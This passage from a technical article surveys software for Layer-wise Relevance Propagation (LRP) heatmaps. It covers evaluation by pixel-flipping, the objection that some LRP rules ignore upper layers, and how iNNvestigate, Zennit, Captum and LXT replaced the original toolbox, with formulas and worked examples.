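The DeepImportance developers used the toolbox's Python code to measure how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a neural network, rather than to make heatmaps. Their method uses LRP to find the neurons in a layer that matter most to the network's decisions, then groups the activation values that each of these neurons takes on the training data. It then counts how many combinations of groups the test inputs produce. Six neurons with three groups each allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so a test set that produces 243 of them covers a third. Low coverage means that the tester should look for more varied inputs.

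In other cases, it is less clear whether researchers used the toolbox. *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018), which applies LRP to the way people walk, cites the toolbox paper, but a citation does not establish which code produced the results. A 2020 study of networks that estimate the age of fish links to the toolbox's repository, but credits the developers of iNNvestigate and an implementation in Keras, which the toolbox did not support. Citation counts therefore overstate how many people ran the software. The clear cases come mostly from the group that wrote it.

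### Deleting the relevant pixels

Each of these studies assumes that relevance marks what the model used. Samek, Binder and colleagues turned the pixel-flipping experiment of the founding paper into a general test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). It works like the test that Binder and colleagues used for renormalization layers, with noise replacing whole regions of the picture, most relevant first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements, the result after $L$ steps is

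$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

averaged over many pictures and random draws. This measures the area above the falling curve, so here a larger value is better. The researchers compared LRP with sensitivity maps and deconvolution on ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes, and LRP came out ahead. *Analyzing Classifiers* applied the same test to the Fisher vector heatmaps and found that they beat a random order, which is a low bar.

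Becker and colleagues also tested a variant with a stronger baseline. Their second network recognised digits from the raw sound wave with 92.53 per cent accuracy, and they set 1 per cent of each recording's samples to zero. Accuracy fell to 92 per cent when they chose the samples at random, to 85 when they chose the loudest, and to 77 when they chose the most relevant according to LRP. The LRP scores clearly contain information about the network, but choosing samples by volume alone produced nearly half as large a drop in accuracy.

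The test also has limits. A picture with patches of noise resembles nothing in the training data, so the noise itself may cause part of the fall in the score. The test depends only on the order of the regions, so it cannot check the size of each region's share.

### Do the upper layers matter?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), who were outside the group, raised a more serious objection in *When Explanations Lie*. They argued that many methods that modify the backward pass produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the network's later layers, which distinguish between classes. Of the methods they examined, only DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, did not have this problem.

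The argument is easiest to follow for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0. Under this rule every neuron divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to one. In the small example network of the first section, the first neuron gives everything to the first input, and the second neuron gives it two thirds and the second input one third. With one column for each neuron, three layers that divide relevance in these proportions have the combined effect

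$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2/3\\0&1/3\end{pmatrix}^3=\begin{pmatrix}1&26/27\\0&1/27\end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns are now nearly identical. The first input receives at least 96 per cent of the relevance whichever neuron it came from at the top, so the layers above, which determined how much relevance each neuron had, have almost no influence on the heatmap. Under the basic rule, shares can be negative, and the columns can move further apart. Its columns are (2, −1) and (2/3, 1/3), and the gap between their first entries grows from 1.33 after one layer to 2.37 after three.

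The objection therefore applies most strongly to the toolbox's α = 1, β = 0 rule. With α = 2, β = 1, some shares are negative and the proof does not directly apply, but the experiments suggested the same problem. The objection also applies to deconvolution and guided backpropagation. It does not apply to the basic rule or to the epsilon rule with a small ε, since both stay close to gradient times input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained similar heatmaps for a cat and a dog in one photograph, which seems to be the same problem.

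The horse finding still holds despite the objection, because the Fisher vector heatmaps used the epsilon rule and an even spread over a few steps, and the edited pictures confirmed them independently. CaffeNet's heatmaps in the 2019 paper are more open to the objection because they used α = 2, β = 1 in every layer, although the change of padding supports what they showed about aeroplanes. Becker and colleagues found that the same recording gave different heatmaps for digit and gender, but this doesn't answer the objection, because they trained a separate network for each task and all the layers differed.

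One reply from LRP's developers is that people should not use a single rule throughout the network. Anders and colleagues maintain that LRP gives excellent results when users follow the recommended composites. A composite with the epsilon rule near the output lets the upper layers determine where relevance enters the convolutional part. Below that point the alpha-beta rule still blurs the relevance, though probably less than in the example, because a convolutional neuron passes relevance only to its own neighbourhood. However, the developers consider the rules that avoid the objection too noisy for deep networks.

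Another reply concerns the randomization test, which critics of heatmaps often rely on. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the heatmap changes. If it barely does, the method supposedly ignores those weights. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Lapuschkin and co-workers (2023) argued against using this test to rank methods. They pointed out that heatmaps that are little more than noise can score very well on it. They also noted that neurons with large activations tend to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights in later layers are random, so an accurate heatmap should keep some of its shape.

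Both points are good, and they undermine the test as a way to rank methods. They do not refute the matrix argument, which involves no randomization. Anyone using the alpha-beta rule can check for the problem by computing heatmaps for two different classes on the same picture. If the heatmaps look alike, they may still show where the network found strong features, but they give little reason to think that those features determined the network's choice between the classes.

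## Why did iNNvestigate, Zennit and Captum take its place?

iNNvestigate, Zennit and Captum replaced the toolbox mainly because its fastest version was a modified copy of the Caffe framework, which reached end of life in 2018, as Anders and colleagues note. Researchers had already begun to build their networks in Keras, and by 2021 Samek and colleagues were describing a general move to PyTorch, which runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it instead of compiling the whole network first.

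Users of these frameworks could still convert a network into a file the toolbox could read. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, counted this extra step as a drawback, because newer packages took the network straight from memory. Conversion also became harder as networks changed. The text format of the Matlab and Python versions lists layers in order, but a network like ResNet has connections that skip some layers and rejoin the network later.

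The other reason was that programmers learned to compute relevance with the gradient functions that every framework already has. This made most of the toolbox's handwritten backward code unnecessary.

### Getting relevance from a gradient call

The awkward step in the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 is sending values back through a layer's altered weights. Alber pointed out that automatic differentiation already does this. The gradient of a linear layer's output with respect to its inputs consists of the layer's weights, so a programmer can copy the layer, alter the copy's weights and request its gradient. Alber's first version of the rule didn't use the gradient this way and covered only two-dimensional convolutions. The second version does, and it covers every kind of convolution with code no longer than the first.

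That code still has to stop at each layer. Samek and colleagues removed the stops with forward hooks, functions that the framework calls whenever a layer has run and that can replace the layer's output. Let $f(a)$ be the layer's normal output for input $a$, and let $z$ be its output with altered weights, plus a small ε. The hook returns

$$z\odot\left[\frac{f(a)}{z}\right]_{\text{const}}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element, and the framework treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The product equals $f(a)$, so the prediction stays the same. The gradient, however, now passes through $z$.

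For the small network from the first section, the whole backward pass takes one ordinary gradient call and one multiplication. The network's inputs are 2 and 1, its two neurons have values 1 and 3, and its score is 5. With negative weights set to zero, the neurons would have values 2 and 3, so the constants are 1/2 and 1. The output neuron's weights are 2 and 1. For the first input, the gradient is 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1 = 2. For the second input, it is 1, since the only path left runs through the second neuron. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives relevances of 4 and 1, which matches the earlier result for this rule.

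This works because a neuron's relevance can be written as its activation times some factor. These factors obey a modified chain rule, and a gradient call applies the chain rule.

The same hook handles the basic rule, the epsilon rule and the gamma rule. The gamma rule adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. It equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and, if no input is negative, approaches the α = 1, β = 0 rule as γ grows. In the small network's lower layer, γ = 1 gives relevances of 4.67 and 0.33, which fall between the basic rule's 6 and −1 and the α = 1, β = 0 rule's 4 and 1.

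Because the framework traverses the network automatically, skip connections need no special code. Samek and colleagues ran LRP on ResNet-50 at about 189 explanations a second, not much slower than on VGG-16, and each explanation took about three times as long as a prediction. But LRP did worse on ResNet-50 in their pixel-flipping test of heatmap quality, which they attributed to the network's less explicit structure.

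Automatic differentiation saves programming effort, but not necessarily computing time. *relevance propagation pytorch* (2021), a tutorial that implements LRP both directly and with gradients, warns that the gradient version can be much slower and use more memory.

### One Keras interface for many methods

iNNvestigate was the first of the three packages, and it came largely from the same people. Four of the toolbox's five authors were among the ten who presented it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, complained that comparing methods took a lot of work because so few had reference implementations. Their package put them behind a single interface:

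```
analyzer = innvestigate.create_analyzer("lrp.epsilon", network)
heatmap  = analyzer.analyze(image)
```

Changing the name in the first line switches to another method. At publication the methods included LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, sensitivity maps, Integrated Gradients, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, and PatternAttribution, which first has to learn from training data which part of each neuron's input is signal. The package also came with a version of the region-replacement test, so that users could compare heatmaps by more than their looks. The developers showed examples for six families of networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, although some methods didn't work on some of them.

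Alber timed iNNvestigate against the toolbox's Caffe version on 512 images, using VGG-16 and averaging ten runs. When both ran on the CPU, iNNvestigate was 27 to 29 times faster. On a GPU, it was 426 to 510 times faster than the toolbox on the CPU. The toolbox's README came to recommend iNNvestigate and reports a speedup of more than 500-fold. That figure is the top of the range and seems to be for deconvolution. For LRP, the speedup was apparently 426-fold with the epsilon rule and 468-fold with a composite.

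The graphics processor accounts for roughly a factor of 16 in those LRP figures, and the software accounts for the rest. Setup took two to three times as long as with the toolbox because TensorFlow had to compile the network first, but this only matters to someone with a few images. Alber was timing his own package, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Even so, a job that took the Caffe version a week would take about 22 minutes at 468 times the speed.

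This made it practical to compute heatmaps for a whole dataset. Alber did so for the ImageNet validation set and found that "basketball" was the class with the least relevance inside the annotators' boxes relative to the relevance outside. VGG-16 appeared to rely on the sports scene rather than the ball, and it classified a basketball without such a scene as a ping-pong ball. Alber showed only a few pictures and edited none of them, so this explanation is promising but unproven.

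### Hooks, composites and canonizers in Zennit

iNNvestigate depended on Keras, and PyTorch users had no complete version of LRP. Anders and colleagues released Zennit for them in 2021, and their journal paper on it followed in January 2026. They also argued that custom rules and combinations of rules took too much effort in iNNvestigate. This is somewhat overstated for simple cases, since Alber's chapter assigns the epsilon rule to dense layers and an alpha-beta rule to convolutions in a class of about a dozen lines. The criticism is more convincing for new architectures, where the user may have to change the network as well as the rules.

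Zennit attaches hooks to each layer before the forward pass. One hook inserts a step just before the layer that leaves the data unchanged. Another stores the values that reach the layer's output during the backward pass. When the backward pass reaches the inserted step, Zennit applies the propagation rule to the stored values and overwrites the gradient with the result. Relevance therefore travels down the network in place of the gradient, so the result doesn't need to be multiplied by the input at the end. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that rules overwrite the gradient, composites assign rules to layers, and canonizers rewrite layers that the rules can't handle directly.

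The toolbox already let users set a rule for each layer. A Zennit composite does this automatically, based on a layer's type, name or position. A ready-made composite called EpsilonGammaBox uses the epsilon rule in dense layers, the gamma rule in convolutions and the box rule in the first convolution. The box rule takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, into account:

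$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^{+}-h_iw_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^{+}-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^{-}\right)}R_j$$

This rule compares each pixel with its least favourable possible value. If pixels range from −3 to 3, a pixel of value 0 with a weight of 1 counts as 0 − (−3) = 3, whereas under the basic rule it would count as 0.

Canonization had no counterpart in the toolbox. It matters most for batch normalization, which many networks apply between a layer's weighted sum $z$ and its ReLU. After training, this step is a fixed linear function, and Zennit merges it into the layer before it:

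$$y=g\,\frac{z-\mu}{s}+t\quad\Rightarrow\quad w'=\frac{g}{s}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{g}{s}(b-\mu)+t$$

Merging batch normalization into the preceding layer doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the heatmap completely. The first neuron of the small network has weights 1 and −1 and a sum of 1. Suppose batch normalization flips the sign and adds 3 (μ = 0, s = 1, g = −1, t = 3), giving an output of 2. If the software skips this step in the backward pass, the rule with α = 1, β = 0 gives all the relevance to the first input. In the merged layer, the weights are −1 and 1, so all the relevance that reaches the inputs goes to the second. The merged version is right because the first input lowers the output.

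Anders and colleagues demonstrate all this on VGG-16 with batch normalization. With other variable names, the central part of their example is:

```
merge = SequentialMergeBatchNorm()
rules = EpsilonGammaBox(low=-3.0, high=3.0, canonizers=[merge])
with Gradient(model=vgg, composite=rules) as explain:
    scores, heat = explain(image, start)
```

The second line sets the pixel range and passes the canonizer to the composite. At the `with` line, Zennit merges the batch normalization layers and then attaches the rules. The variable `start` holds a 1 for the class to explain and a 0 for the other 999, so the relevance begins at 1 rather than at the class score. The last line runs the network forwards and backwards. When the block ends, Zennit restores the original network. The published example uses random pixels and an untrained network, so its heatmap is meaningless until the user substitutes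 a real image and a trained network.

ResNet needs a different canonizer because PyTorch's hooks attach to layers, and the addition where a skip connection rejoins the network is written as `+` rather than as a layer. Zennit temporarily replaces it with a layer that adds, then divides relevance between the two branches according to what each contributed. In the GitHub thread *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, one commenter had seen the gamma rule become unstable with this canonization in several unrelated programs, and the same instability when the box rule's bounds were too low.

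Anders and colleagues also built two companion programs for analyzing and browsing heatmaps, tasks the toolbox left to its users. CoRelAy runs analyses such as SpRAy over a whole dataset. It saves each intermediate result under a code computed from the data and settings, so users can change the number of clusters without repeating the earlier steps. ViRelAy shows the results in a web browser, where users can select points on a two-dimensional map to see the matching pictures and heatmaps.

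### What does Captum's LRP support?

Captum is the PyTorch project's explanation library. Meta AI (2021) announced version 0.4 on 21 September, with LRP as a new method developed in collaboration with TU Berlin. LRP was a small part of the release, which also added tests for human-defined concepts and tools for measuring a network's robustness. Captum's LRP appealed to many PyTorch users because they could try it alongside many other methods in a library they already had.

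According to the documentation for Captum's *LRP*, users can set a rule for any layer through its `rule` attribute, and Captum otherwise applies a default for the layer's type. Captum's source code has a general class for propagation rules. SoftwareMill's *Source code for foxai.explainer.computer_vision.algorithm.lrp*, part of a library built on Captum, imports both an epsilon and a gamma rule from Captum. A bug report from January 2024 concerns a third rule, for α = 1, β = 0. Anders and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that Captum supports only the epsilon rule and has no interface for custom rules or for assigning rules to parts of a network.

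Anders and colleagues were assessing a competitor, but an oversight is at least as likely as bias. The extra rules are in a module whose name begins with an underscore, which marks internal code in Python, and the paper also calls Captum highly customizable. Part of the criticism is correct. Captum has no canonizers and no ready-made composites in Zennit's sense, so a user who wants the recommended mixture of rules has to set them layer by layer.

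The rule should keep only the positive contributions, but according to the bug report on GitHub, Captum only removes the negative weights. After a ReLU this makes no difference, because no input is negative. Alber's code takes the same shortcut, but only in layers that follow a ReLU. Suppose a neuron has inputs of −2 and 3, both with a weight of 1. Only the second contribution is positive, so the second input should receive all the relevance. With the shortcut, the inputs receive −2 and 3 times the neuron's relevance. Normalised pixel values are often negative, so this error is most likely in the first layer of an image network.

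The report was still open on GitHub in spring 2024, and it is unclear whether Captum's developers have fixed the rule since. Until that is known, it is safest to use the rule only in layers that follow a ReLU.

Captum also scales its results differently, dividing relevance by the class score so that the values should sum to 1. For the small network, the basic rule's 6 and −1 would become 1.2 and −0.2, and users have to multiply them by 5 to compare them with another package's output. On request, Captum also reports the difference between the total relevance and the score, which is a convenient check for leaks.

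### How do the packages compare in 2026?

The table lists the main LRP rules only. Zennit's documentation lists several more, as well as rules for other methods.

| | LRP Toolbox | iNNvestigate | Zennit | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Caffe, Matlab, Python | Keras with TensorFlow | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| LRP rules | Basic, epsilon, alpha-beta, flat, w-squared | Basic, epsilon, alpha-beta | Epsilon, alpha-beta, gamma, flat, w-squared, box | Epsilon, gamma, α = 1 with β = 0 |
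| Rules per layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ready-made composites | Yes, set on each layer |
| Canonization | No | No | Yes | No |
| Graphics processor | Python version only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintained in 2026 | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The two "probably" entries rest on indirect evidence. Anders and colleagues mark DeepExplain as unmaintained since August 2020 and TorchRay since October 2019, but don't say this of iNNvestigate or Captum. DeepExplain ran on Keras and TorchRay on PyTorch, so using a popular framework was not enough to keep a package maintained.

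Researchers moved to newer tools gradually. In 2019 Kohlbrenner and colleagues still used the toolbox alongside iNNvestigate, and a brain-imaging study used iNNvestigate as late as 2025. Researchers with a working Keras network had little reason to move it to PyTorch just to produce heatmaps. For a new project on image networks in PyTorch, Zennit is the better choice if LRP is the main method, and Captum if LRP is one of several to compare.

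### Transformers

None of the four packages was designed for transformers, the networks behind large language models. Attention layers in transformers multiply activations by other activations, so there are no fixed weights for distributing the relevance. In 2019 Alber still listed attention as an open problem for most methods of this kind. LXT, a PyTorch library whose method was presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, extends LRP to these layers in language and image models. Lapuschkin and Samek co-authored it, and its documentation says it is under active development.

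LXT also computes relevance with a gradient call. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains the method for SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. In the backward pass, LXT replaces the function's slope with its output divided by its input. For an input of 2, SiLU outputs 1.76 and has a slope of 1.09. Multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18, which is more than the output. Multiplying the input by the ratio, 0.88, gives 1.76, which matches the output, so no relevance is added. LXT includes a second version that writes out every rule explicitly, which is slower but easier to follow.

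Other developers have begun to build on this code. The rules in tdhook, a newer PyTorch library, are adapted from both Zennit and LXT.
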